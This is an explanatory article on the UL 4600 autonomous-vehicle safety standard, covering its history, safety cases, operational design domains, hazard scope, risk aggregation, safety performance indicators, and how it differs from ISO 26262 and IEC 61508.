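# UL 4600 and the scope of hazards for autonomous products

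## What UL 4600 is and the terms needed to read it

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging whether the developer of a driverless vehicle has made a sound case that the vehicle is safe. Its full title is *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, mainly robotaxis, driverless delivery vehicles and, since 2023, heavy trucks. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published the first edition in April 2020. Compliance is voluntary.

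A driverless car can create a hazard even when its sensors work, its software runs as written and no part has failed. For example, it may turn into a street where a house is on fire and meet a crowd, hoses across the road and a firefighter waving traffic back. If it finds no path that it rates as safe, it may stop where the next fire engine needs to pass. UL 4600 requires the developer to argue, before the car goes into service, that the risk from situations like this one is acceptable.

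*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts that emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases injured a person. The cars created risk by delaying crews and diverting their attention from the emergency. In other incidents, robotaxis dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along a street.

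### Origin and editions

Work on UL 4600 began shortly after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It was the first recorded traffic fatality involving an autonomous vehicle. A month later Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about autonomous vehicles at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Deborah Prince, a standards manager at the organization, then approached him about writing a standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Philip Koopman, the engineer who later wrote with Widen, was Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote the original proposal and was the lead technical contributor.

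Underwriters Laboratories had a draft by March 2019 and was still assembling a panel to revise it (UL Standards & Engagement, *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2019). UL Standards & Engagement is the current name of the standards-writing body. A review draft came out in October, and the panel received the text for its vote in December. That voting version is free to download and differs only slightly from the first edition, so researchers sometimes cite it instead. The panel's 31 members came from developers such as Aurora, Argo AI and Uber, from Nissan and Intel, and from an insurer, a consumer group, universities and the US Department of Transportation. They received hundreds of outside comments before approving the 281-page document.

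The second edition, dated 15 March 2022, revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment, and added a requirement that an occupant be able to get out safely on demand. The third edition, dated March 2023, extended the standard to trucks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* explains that a separate panel had been working on a trucking standard, UL 4600-2, until its members concluded that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need two documents.

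No fourth edition seems to have followed. The American National Standards Institute's web store lists the 2023 text as the most recent, and the paper *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (August 2026) also cites that edition. Underwriters Laboratories expected in 2020 to revise the standard about once a year, so revisions have been slower than planned. Engineers still use the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines it with ISO 5083, a standard on how to design, verify and validate automated driving systems.

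### Safety cases and goal-based standards

A developer following UL 4600 produces a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition comes from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, and requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

A safety case has three kinds of ingredient. A *claim* is a statement about the vehicle that could turn out to be false. The *evidence* is what the developer has measured, tested or analysed. The *argument* connects the two, by giving the reasons why this evidence, if it is good, makes that claim true. For the car at the fire, one small piece of a safety case might look like this (the example is invented):

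- Claim: the car never blocks a fire engine at an emergency scene for more than ten seconds.
- Argument: the car recognises most emergency scenes early enough to turn away, and when it does not, a remote operator can move it within ten seconds.
- Evidence: detection rates on recordings of real emergency scenes, and timed drills with remote operators and the city's fire department.

Each line can be wrong for a different reason. Drills on quiet afternoons are weak evidence about a night when forty cars request help at once. The argument also assumes a working phone link, so the developer needs another claim about the link, with its own argument and evidence. A full safety case is therefore a large tree of claims, with "this vehicle is acceptably safe" at the top and test reports at the bottom.

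Some branches of the tree may belong to suppliers. *Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars* (Lee and Ihm, 2021) describes how a company that sells a sensor can give the vehicle maker the safety information it needs without disclosing how the sensor works inside. UL 4600 treats the sensor as an "element out of context" and defines an interface for connecting the sensor's part of the argument to the rest.

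UL 4600 is a *goal-based standard*, which sets out what the developer must show but leaves the choice of design and methods to the developer. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, by contrast, consist of specific tests for specific safety features, which a vehicle passes or fails. UL 4600 contains no such tests and does not require any particular technology, such as lidar, the laser-based sensor that many driverless cars carry. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. "We're standardizing the safety case." An earlier medical standard for infusion pumps uses the same approach.

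UL 4600 is goal-based mainly because in 2020 nobody knew what the right design or test would be. Lee and Ihm add that each maker combines artificial intelligence techniques in its own way, so a prescriptive standard would need a separate technical proof for a very large number of combinations, and an amendment whenever the industry discovered a new danger. The drawback of a goal-based standard is that it relies far more on judgement, because an inspector has to decide whether the argument in a safety case is sound rather than just run a test procedure.

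Developers may build what they like under UL 4600, but they must explain its safety by the standard's rules, some of which are quite specific. Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) shows that the first edition required a hazard log, although the developer could fill it by any reasonable method. The standard also has rules for perception, the car's ability to detect what is around it. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which worked from the voting version, a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably must report at least the rates of false negatives (real objects that the car misses) and false positives ("ghost" objects that are not there). UL 4600 sets no maximum for either rate.

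### Item, operational design domain and prompt element

The safety case covers what UL 4600 calls the *item*, which is the vehicle together with the infrastructure, services and processes that its safety relies on. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) uses this word because "system" or "product" might lead a reader to think only of the vehicle. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that observers blamed on an overloaded mobile phone network during a concert, although the concert did not reach the streets where the cars were stranded. If the cars need the network to start moving again, the network is part of the item, and the safety case must also address its failure. In Lee and Ihm's example, a developer who relies on a car wash to keep the cameras clean has made the car wash part of the safety argument. A convoy of trucks can also be a single item.

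A safety case holds only under stated conditions. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to function, such as certain streets, below a certain speed and without snow. The idea is older than driverless cars, but it used to depend on a person to stay within the limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to know which weather the aircraft cannot handle and avoid it. Koopman and Widen point out that without a driver, the vehicle itself has to refuse a trip that would take it outside the ODD, and it has to do something acceptably safe when events push it out on short notice. A street that was well inside the ODD can fall outside it within an hour if a house there catches fire.

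Most of UL 4600's text is there to keep developers from overlooking things. Each numbered clause states a requirement, followed by a list of *prompt elements*, topics that the safety case must or should consider. Koopman has called them a list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things". Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle, black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt, a fire in a tunnel and rain in the desert. The clauses are grouped into chapters that run from risk assessment and interaction with people, through the autonomy functions, software and data, to maintenance. The next chapter covers *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds, including after the vehicles are on the road.

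Prompt elements come in four grades. Lee and Ihm, writing about the first edition, explain them as follows.

| Grade | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow the text exactly as written. |
| Required | Follow the text as written, unless the nature of the thing in question makes this impossible. In that case, explain why and adapt it. |
| Highly recommended | Follow the text where possible. The developer may omit it, depending on the circumstances. |
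| Recommended | Following the text improves the safety case, but the developer is free to leave it out. |

The numbered clauses, like mandatory prompts, must be followed exactly as written. Alongside the prompts, the standard also includes notes on *pitfalls*, which describe mistakes that developers easily make in their arguments, and notes on *conformance*, which explain how an assessor should check the clause.

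A prompt's grade affects whether a developer can skip it. One prompt in the chapter on risk concerns adding up the risks of the whole item, whereas the car industry usually deals with each hazard separately. This prompt is only highly recommended, so a developer may have grounds to skip it. Koopman tells people alarmed by the document's length that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". This is true of prompts in the lower two grades, and of required prompts if the developer explains the omission. According to Lee and Ihm, mandatory prompts cannot be skipped.

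UL also describes the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever their own vehicle and ODD require, so working through every listed prompt is not enough.

### Who checks the safety case

Conformance requires a self-assessment by the developer and an assessment by someone independent. The panel disagreed most about how independent that second assessor had to be. Carmakers have traditionally certified their own products, and one group of companies wanted to keep it that way. Another group wanted fully external certification and could point to the Boeing 737 Max, whose crashes had raised doubts about letting a manufacturer's employees inspect its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. According to a press account reprinted in embedded-analog-intelligence's *New Standard, UL 4600, addresses evaluation of autonomous products* (2020), the panel settled on an "independent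 assessor" who may work for the developer, provided that the company gives a credible argument for that person's independence. Koopman called this a first step and said "we can fix it next year" if it doesn't work.

The panel changed the assessor's role in the second edition. Under the first, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, and experts within the development team scrutinized the technical content. Koopman's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* explains that the independent assessor must now examine the technical substance too. In the example above, a first-edition assessor would mainly have checked that the ten-second claim had an argument and evidence attached, while a second-edition assessor also has to check whether the drills were realistic. The independent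 assessor can still be an employee of the same company, although Koopman has encouraged companies to hire an outside firm.

The public may learn nothing about the result of an assessment. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The developer does not have to show the safety case to outsiders, and the assessment report covers how far the developer has met the requirements but not the contents of the case. A successful assessment does not earn a label. The body that writes UL 4600 does not sell assessments, though a separate for-profit company, also called UL, does assess products against standards and had a seat on the panel.

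When it published the first edition, Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety, and that it does not address the ethics of deciding to release a product. Under the standard, an item is "safe" if its remaining risk, after all precautions, is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and "acceptable" means sufficient to reach the overall level of risk that the safety case determines. The developer writes the safety case, so two companies could aim for quite different crash rates and both conform if each argued its case well enough. The ten seconds in the fire-engine example would likewise be the developer's own figure, which it would have to defend to the assessor.

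## Which sources of harm a UL 4600 safety case must cover

UL 4600 lets developers set their own risk target but gives them much less freedom over which sources of risk to count. The third edition's scope statement lists nine topics the standard covers (UL, 2023). Seven are sources of harm, and the other two concern the kinds of argument a developer may use.

Most of the seven sources of harm can lead to a crash in a car that has no fault. A *fault*, in the everyday engineering sense, is something broken or wrongly built, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. UL does not sort its list this way, so the middle column of the table below is an interpretation. The farm field example comes from UL, and the rest are illustrations.

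| Source of harm | Does it need a fault? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured environments | No | A car has to park in a farm field among cows and hay bales. |
| Inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data | Not always | Low sun blinds a camera that is in perfect order. |
| Inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training and test data | Not in the vehicle | The training images contain almost no wheelchairs. |
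| Imprecise or incomplete simulation models | Not in the vehicle | Simulated tyres grip wet leaves better than real ones do. |
| Defects and failures of hardware and software | Yes | A lidar unit loses power. |
| Human acts and omissions, accidental or malicious | No | A passer-by puts a traffic cone on the bonnet. |
| The lifecycle, from design to retirement | Sometimes | A mechanic misaligns a sensor, or a new kind of scooter appears on the streets. |

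UL does not presume a structured environment. A developer may decide that its cars need marked and mapped roads, but it has to state this in the safety case. In one of UL's examples, a driverless car is the first vehicle to enter a farm field used as an overflow car park for an event. Parts of the ground are unfit for driving or parking, and there are no lane markings, positioning beacons or attendants. In another, a truck crosses a paved median to get round a blockage and may end up in a lane of oncoming traffic. In a third, at the scene of a fire, injured people at the exits are ordering robotaxis to take them to hospital.

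Sensor data is incomplete even when the sensors work as designed. Koopman and Widen point out that some radar pulses never return, that every sensor has a limited range and that some objects block others from view. The car therefore always acts on a partly wrong model of the street, and the developer has to argue that it is still safe.

Bad data can be harder to notice than a bad sensor. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a hypothetical system that has learned, from an accidental pattern in its training data, that shirt colour predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road. The test planners do not know this, so they vary the pedestrian's size, the weather and the clutter in the scene, but have no reason to vary shirt colour. The car could pass every test and still misjudge a pedestrian because of their shirt. UL 4600's entry on data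 covers training data, test data, field reports and anything else the developer uses for validation.

The entry on defects extends beyond the car to communications, data processing, engineering tools and supporting infrastructure. The entry on people includes passengers, pedestrians, other road users, cargo handlers, mechanics and inspectors, both when they create risk and when they reduce it. The lifecycle entry also covers changes in the surroundings, such as new types of object or new habits among road users, which can make a safety case unsound even if the car has not changed.

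It isn't always clear what counts as a fault. Koopman, Kane and Black found widespread confusion about "fault" and "failure", especially when the problem comes from a gap in the requirements or from a car operating outside its intended conditions. For example, someone could reasonably call a biased training set a fault in the development process. UL 4600 requires the developer to deal with the training set whether or not it is called a fault. The label can matter under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, because that standard covers only hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour.

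The two remaining topics let a developer reuse other work. Conformance with ISO 26262, or with ISO 21448, which deals with technical limitations and incomplete specifications, can support part of the safety case. Different subsystems may also follow different functional safety standards. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman expects most teams to use either ISO 26262 or the US military standard MIL-STD-882, but UL 4600 requires neither. It is meant to ensure that the team addresses anything important that its chosen standards don't cover.

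### Identifying hazards

Clause 6.3.1 of the April 2020 edition requires the developer to act on this list: "Potentially relevant hazards shall be identified." Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues quote it in *Risk Management Core* (2023) as one of the requirements that any method for managing the risk of automated driving should meet. The wording may have changed since, because the second edition revised the chapter on hazards. It also rewrote the chapter on terminology, though Koopman explained at the time that the intended meanings stayed substantially the same.

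UL 4600's own definition of "hazard" is harder to quote. Koopman and Widen's summary of the standard's core terms covers "safe", "acceptable", "risk", "loss" and "safety case", but not "hazard". Salem and colleagues use "potential source of harm", which they take from other standards, including ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for writers of safety standards. Readers who want UL 4600's exact words need the document itself, either the voting version that UL (2019) released for personal use or the published standard, which is free to view online after registration, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. "Potential source of harm" fits the scope list as long as no condition is added about what the source must be.

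Salem and colleagues also distinguish a hazard from a *hazardous event*, which is a hazard as it occurs in a particular scenario. For example, a car standing still in a traffic lane is a hazard, and that car standing just beyond a blind bend as a lorry approaches on ice is a hazardous event. The distinction matters because the probability and severity of harm depend on the scenario, and a car standing still in an empty side street at noon may present almost no risk.

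The developer records all this in the hazard log, which lists each hazard and how far the developer has dealt with it. Salem and colleagues recommend keeping the log in use after the cars are on the road, so that the developer can add any unforeseen unsafe scenarios the cars encounter.

The prompt elements give the log a starting point. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, call them "seeded hazard lists". Developers are likely to want to strike out the stranger entries, but Koopman, Kane and Black warn against doing so on instinct. A team might dismiss a lightning strike on a moving car as unrealistic, although such strikes are on record. The team has to include lightning in the risk analysis, and may then find, with data, that the risk is small enough to accept. The standard does not require the car to keep driving after a strike.

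### Leaving a condition out of the operational design domain

UL expects the developer of a driverless car to consider situations such as being in a farm field or at a fire, and to argue that the risk is acceptable. The car need not provide its full service there. It is often easiest to leave such a situation out of the ODD, but the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself lead to unacceptable risk. For example, a car whose ODD excludes snow may still be caught in a snowfall.

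UL illustrates the rule with two examples, unpaved roads and snow. Together they suggest the following steps:

1. Decide whether the car will operate in the condition or whether the ODD will exclude it.
2. If the ODD excludes it, show how the car stays out of it.
3. Show what the car does if it meets the condition anyway.
4. Estimate how often this will happen and how much harm it could do, and argue that the resulting risk is acceptable.

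The developer deals with the unpaved roads mostly in the second step. It argues that its maps leave out every unpaved road and that geofencing, a software boundary the car does not cross, keeps the car on mapped roads. This is not enough on its own, because a paved road under repair can lose its lane markings while traffic still uses it. The developer must also argue that it finds out about such roads quickly.

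Snow illustrates the third and fourth steps. A company can keep its cars parked when snow is forecast, but sometimes it snows unexpectedly mid-trip. In UL's example, the developer argues that the car can still end its trip by stopping in its lane. A car stopped there endangers others, so the developer must also show evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the extra risk to be acceptable.

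UL gives no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose that unforecast snow catches the car on 1 mission in 5,000, and that 1 in 10,000 in-lane stops ends in a collision. Then the rate of collisions from this source is

1/5,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/50,000,000,

or one collision per 50 million missions. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day would have one about every seven years. If the same company expanded to a mountain town where unforecast snow catches 1 mission in 50, a fleet of the same size there would have one every 25 days. The car and its software would be identical in both places, but the argument would hold in only one of them.

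An assessor could also question the first result, because the calculation assumes that the car always notices the snow. Koopman and Widen consider it even harder for a car to recognise that it has left its ODD than to make a reasonable stop afterwards. If the car failed to notice 1 snowfall in 100 and drove on, and 1 in 100 of those drives ended in a collision, this would add another collision per 50 million missions, doubling the total.

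The figure for in-lane stops is doubtful too. The developer may have measured it on single cars that stopped on ordinary days, which is a poor guide to the risk when snow stops many cars at once. At 20,000 missions a day, a rate of 1 in 5,000 gives about 1,460 interrupted trips a year. These will not be spread evenly at four a day, and may all come on two evenings, each leaving some 700 cars standing in traffic lanes, in the way of snowploughs and ambulances.

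Salem and colleagues quote prompt 6.1.1.3.b from the 2020 edition. If a developer calculates the probability of an incident, the result should include both a probability and a degree of confidence for the entire causal chain. In the snow example, the chain runs from the missed forecast, through the car's recognition of snow and its stop, to the driver behind who fails to brake in time. The developer would therefore need good data on the drivers as well as the weather.

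### Loss, risk, acceptable and safe

The argument about snow has so far covered only collisions, but UL 4600's core definitions are broader. The table paraphrases Koopman and Widen's summary of those definitions.

| Term | Meaning in UL 4600 |
|---|---|
| Loss | A substantive adverse outcome, from damage to property or the environment, through injury to or death of animals, to human injury or death |
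| Risk | The probability that a loss event occurs, combined with the severity of that event |
| Acceptable | Sufficient to achieve the overall risk for the item that the safety case determines |
| Safe | Having an acceptable risk for the item as a whole, after mitigation, as the safety case defines it |

Under UL 4600, a robotaxi that kills a dog or knocks down a garden wall has caused a loss, even if no person was nearby. ISO 26262, by contrast, defines harm as injury to people. A robotaxi that delays a fire engine is a less clear-cut case under UL 4600. The delay matters if it can lead to injury or damage, for instance by letting a house burn for longer, but the definition of loss does not explicitly include the disruption itself. Koopman and Widen have proposed wider definitions that would explicitly include such effects on society.

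UL 4600 leaves the target for risk to the developer. Salem and colleagues note that a 2022 European Union regulation also lets the manufacturer of an automated driving system define the criteria for acceptable risk. Such criteria take several forms, including a number of deaths per year, a number of severe accidents per year, or a general requirement that the safety benefits outweigh the new risks. A developer who uses one form cannot easily compare the result with a limit in another.

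UL 4600 defines acceptability for the item as a whole, so a developer cannot establish it just by checking each hazard separately.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose a developer has found five sources of loss: unforecast snow, glare on the cameras, faulty repairs, software defects and pedestrians who behave in unexpected ways. It estimates that each will cause 0.3 losses per 100 million km. Its limit for any single source is 0.5, so all five pass. But five times 0.3 is 1.5, and if the developer has also set a limit of 1 loss per 100 million km for the whole vehicle, the car fails. (All these figures are invented.)

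Prompt element 6.1.1.3.a covers this addition of risks across the item. A developer who skips this highly recommended prompt must still show in another way that the overall risk is acceptable, because the definition of "safe" refers to the item as a whole.

An advantage of the sum over a limit for each hazard is that it does not depend on how finely the developer divides the hazards. If the developer in the example had logged all five sources as a single hazard, "collision in difficult conditions", that hazard would have scored 1.5 and failed the limit. Logged separately, all five pass, although the car is no safer and the total is still 1.5.

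The effect is even stronger for very rare hazards. Koopman and Widen are concerned that the hazards of public roads may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that there are a great many kinds, each extremely rare. If 2,000 such kinds each caused 0.001 losses per 100 million km, each would be at 1/500 of the 0.5 limit for a single source, and a busy engineer would probably overlook it. Together they would cause 2 losses per 100 million km, double the limit for the vehicle.

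To add up risks, a developer must weight losses by severity, since a death is worse than a dented bumper. UL treats how to compare the severity of different losses as an ethical issue outside the standard, so the total depends partly on a value judgement that UL 4600 leaves to others. The developer must also avoid counting the same crash twice, for example once under glare and again under pedestrians. The sum can include only sources of harm that somebody has thought of. If a developer knows about 1,000 of the 2,000 rare kinds, its total will be too low by half, and it won't be able to detect the error from the calculation.

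### Testing the argument after release

Road tests before release cannot close this gap. Koopman and Wagner calculate in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that ten million test miles without a serious incident would still be a hundred times too few to prove that a car is as safe as a typical human driver. So when a company first deploys driverless cars, it is still quite uncertain whether its safety argument is right. Koopman and Widen explain that UL 4600 deals with this uncertainty by requiring safety performance indicators (SPIs) and feedback from cars in the field.

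Chapter 16 of the standard defines SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety. This definition was so general that people began to call almost any measurement an SPI. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed a narrower one, in which an SPI consists of a metric and a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. The metric's values must come from measurement, not theory. The SPI supports the claim until the metric crosses the threshold, at which point the claim is false and the developer has to repair the safety case.

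By this definition, "camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not yet an SPI because it has no threshold. The developer can't set one without working out what the other sensors catch. How smoothly the vehicle corners is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. Koopman and Kane call cornering smoothness a key performance indicator, the usual business term for a measure of how well a product does its job.

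The snow argument could have at least three SPIs, again with invented thresholds:

| Claim | What the developer measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unforecast snow is rare in this city. | Share of missions that it interrupts | 1 in 5,000 |
| The car notices snow. | Share of snowfalls that it misses | 1 in 100 |
| In-lane stops seldom lead to collisions. | Collisions per stop | 1 in 10,000 |

The developer can check the first claim within a winter or two, but the third is much harder. With 1,460 stops a year, a fleet that exactly met the threshold would have one collision in about seven years, so two years without a collision would prove very little. The developer would do better to measure a more frequent event that tends to precede collisions, such as hard braking by the driver behind.

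Engineers call this kind of measurement a *leading* metric, and a count of the losses themselves a *lagging* metric. Koopman and Kane allow both as SPIs, along with measurements of the organization's own work, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or serious defects per thousand lines of code. Some SPIs are therefore in use long before release.

A single bad event does not always break a threshold. In an example from Koopman and Kane, a developer has budgeted for one incident of a certain type per 100 million km, and a car then has one. It might be the incident the budget allows for or the start of a trend, and only the whole fleet's record can help to tell which. If incidents happen independently and the true rate equals the budget, the fleet has about a 63% chance of at least one in its first 100 million km, so one incident over that distance is no cause for alarm. Four or more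 over that distance would be suspicious, since the chance is only about 2%. So would one within the first million kilometres, which has a chance of about 1%.

This is why Koopman and Kane distinguish an SPI from a safety monitor, which watches a single car and may shut it down. An individual car could do nothing useful about many SPI violations, so the people responsible for the safety case have to act. According to Fratrik and Nneji, they look for the root cause, which may lie in testing, operations, procedures or the training data, and use what they find to improve the vehicle, the safety case and the estimate of risk.

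SPIs can also reveal, at least in part, hazards that nobody listed. A count of all collisions per 100 million km includes those whose causes are missing from the hazard log, but it gives a warning only after the collisions have happened. Earlier warnings depend on the developer's foresight, because it can only set a threshold for something it has thought of measuring.

### What UL 4600 leaves out

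UL 4600 deliberately does not cover how to make sure that a human can supervise or take over the driving safely, which is the largest gap in its scope. UL explains the boundary with the example of a car that may hand control to a qualified driver after a ten-second warning. The standard covers cases where the car gives less than ten seconds, or where a brake defect keeps the driver from regaining control. It does not cover whether ten seconds is long enough for a person to take over, or whether that person is licensed, awake or sitting in the right position.

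The same boundary applies to remote driving. UL 4600 covers whether the car responds properly to remote commands and sends its data out correctly, but not whether a remote operator can drive it safely. If a developer argues that a remote operator will steer a stranded robotaxi out of a fire engine's way, the standard therefore helps support the claims about the car, but the developer needs another basis for the claims about the operator. Road tests of prototypes are also out of scope to the extent that their safety relies on the human behind the wheel.

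UL 4600's scope is somewhat different for people in other roles. If the safety case relies on a mechanic to inspect the sensors every week, the developer has to identify this contribution to safety. The standard does not specify how to ensure that the mechanic does the inspections well, which would involve psychology and staff management.

UL 4600 also excludes legal and ethical questions. UL's examples are legal liability, how long a company should keep its records, and what level of risk is acceptable to society.

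UL 4600 leaves out much of ordinary vehicle safety, such as seat belts, airbags, battery design, sharp edges and the closing force of electric windows, because other standards and regulations already cover it. UL still expects the safety case to refer to these topics where they are relevant. For example, if a driverless car relies on its airbags to reduce the severity of a crash, the developer must address them, even though UL 4600 has no list of prompts about airbags.

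UL 4600 covers security only partly. It requires a security plan and includes some prompts on threats that may be specific to driverless vehicles, but leaves the rest to other documents. Physical attacks and foreseeable misuse are fully in scope. The safety case must therefore cover a vandal smashing a sensor, while detailed defences against a hacker breaking into the company's servers belong mostly in the security plan.

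## The case for tying hazards to malfunction: IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

UL 4600 covers many sources of harm that involve no fault. ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, is narrower and counts a source of harm as a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour causes it. The case for this limit is that it divides the work between standards. Engineers use ISO 26262 for broken parts and faulty software, and another standard, with its own methods, for problems such as low sun or a badly chosen driving rule.

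IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, only partly supports tying hazards to malfunction, because its definition of a hazard does not mention malfunction.

### From hazard to unreasonable risk in ISO 26262

A short chain of definitions determines what ISO 26262 covers. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) together quote the first-edition wording used below.

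- *Hazard*: "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item".
- *Malfunctioning behaviour*: "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent".
- *Harm*: physical injury or damage to people's health.
- *Risk*: the probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity.
- *Unreasonable risk*: risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
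- *Functional safety*: the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems cause.

The item in ISO 26262 is usually much smaller than in UL 4600. It is the system, or group of systems, that carries out a vehicle function such as emergency braking. A phone network or a car wash would not normally be part of it.

The guideline part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) uses an airbag to illustrate the chain from hazard to design. One hazard is that the airbag inflates when it should not. The team derives a *safety goal* from this hazard, a top-level requirement that the airbag inflate only in a crash that requires it. The design might include two accelerometers that point in different directions and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag inflates.

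Suppose an airbag inflates on time in a real crash, and its normal force injures a small passenger. The airbag worked as designed, so ISO 26262 does not treat the injury as the result of a hazard. The guidelines expressly exclude "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed. The vocabulary part of the 2011 edition had the same exclusion, but the 2018 revision of that part deleted it. The deletion seems to have changed little, because both editions cover only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

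ISO traces malfunctions back to their causes in steps. A *fault*, such as a cracked solder joint, can produce an *error*, such as a wrong distance reading, which can produce a *failure*, such as braking for no reason. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system. Only some failures of the whole item are hazards, because the surroundings also have to make an accident possible. ISO's example is a car that starts to jerk as it pulls out across an intersection.

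Faults in ISO 26262 include more than physical defects. The standard distinguishes *random* hardware faults, which occur in individual parts, from *systematic* faults, which come from mistakes in the design or specification and include all software faults.

ISO 26262's chain of definitions ends in a judgement about society's values rather than a number, so on this point the standard is no more definite than UL 4600. Van Eikema Hommes, in a report for the US road safety regulator, found no further definition of "unreasonable risk" in ISO 26262 and suggested that a precise one would improve such standards.

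### Hazards in IEC 61508

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), the first edition of IEC 61508's definitions, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". It takes this wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51 and adds no condition about the cause. IEC replaced this edition in 2010, and *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2010 text as consistent with this definition. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition adds definitions related to artificial intelligence, among other changes.

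IEC 61508 is narrower than UL 4600 because it covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) explains the idea with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The blade is a hazard even without a malfunction, because it can amputate an operator's hand while turning as designed. The hazard analysis might show that the blade must stop within one second once somebody lifts the cover 5 mm. IEC 61508 then sets requirements for the interlock, circuit, motor and brake that must stop it in time.

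The standard can cover one protection against a harm and exclude another. A sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats counts as functional safety because it has to respond correctly to what it measures. Heat-resistant insulation could protect people from the same hazard, but IEC does not class it as functional safety.

Under IEC 61508, a machine that is working perfectly can still be a hazard, and the standard covers whether the electronic protection against that hazard works. In ISO 26262, by contrast, a hazard exists only when the system itself malfunctions.

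IEC 61508 is based on equipment, such as an industrial plant, with safety functions that engineers can identify as such and may build as a separate protection system. ISO says it departed from this model because engineers cannot always distinguish the safety functions in a car, whose safety depends on how its control systems behave. This probably explains why ISO 26262 has engineers look for hazards in the control system's behaviour, but it does not by itself explain why that behaviour has to be a malfunction.

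### What engineers gain from the limit

A team can make a fairly complete list of the ways a function may go wrong. Steering, for instance, can act without a command, fail to act, or act too strongly or too late. Companies seldom publish such lists, but Stolte and colleagues published a full one for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on German motorways by following a works vehicle along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h. They listed the vehicle's functions, how each could malfunction, which hazards would result and in which scenarios those hazards would matter. They ended up with 17 safety goals.

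One goal was that the vehicle must not cross the line at the edge of the hard shoulder. At first, this placed strict requirements on the sensors, the control logic and the steering. The team then added a separate goal that limited the steering angle, so that a malfunction could only make the vehicle drift slowly into the next lane, giving other drivers more time to react. The steering limit now carried the strictest rating, so the sensors and control logic could meet a lower one.

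These ratings are *automotive safety integrity levels*, or ASILs. Schildbach explains that a team obtains them by adding three scores:

- exposure, from 0 to 4, for how often the car is in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous
- severity, from 0 to 3, for how badly it could injure someone
- controllability, from 0 to 3, for how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm.

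A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. If the total is lower or any score is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. In an invented example, steering that locks at motorway speed might score 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, and wipers that stop in heavy rain might score 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The third score assumes that the car has a driver, which is not true of a driverless car.

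The level then determines how reliable the hardware must be. Engineers count failures in *fit*, where 1 fit is one failure per billion hours. According to Schildbach, the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is 10 fit at ASIL D and 100 fit at ASIL C and B. If a million cars each drove 300 hours a year, they would total 300 million hours, so at 10 fit about three would violate the goal each year. If the control computer accounts for 3 fit, 7 fit remain for the sensors, wiring and other parts.

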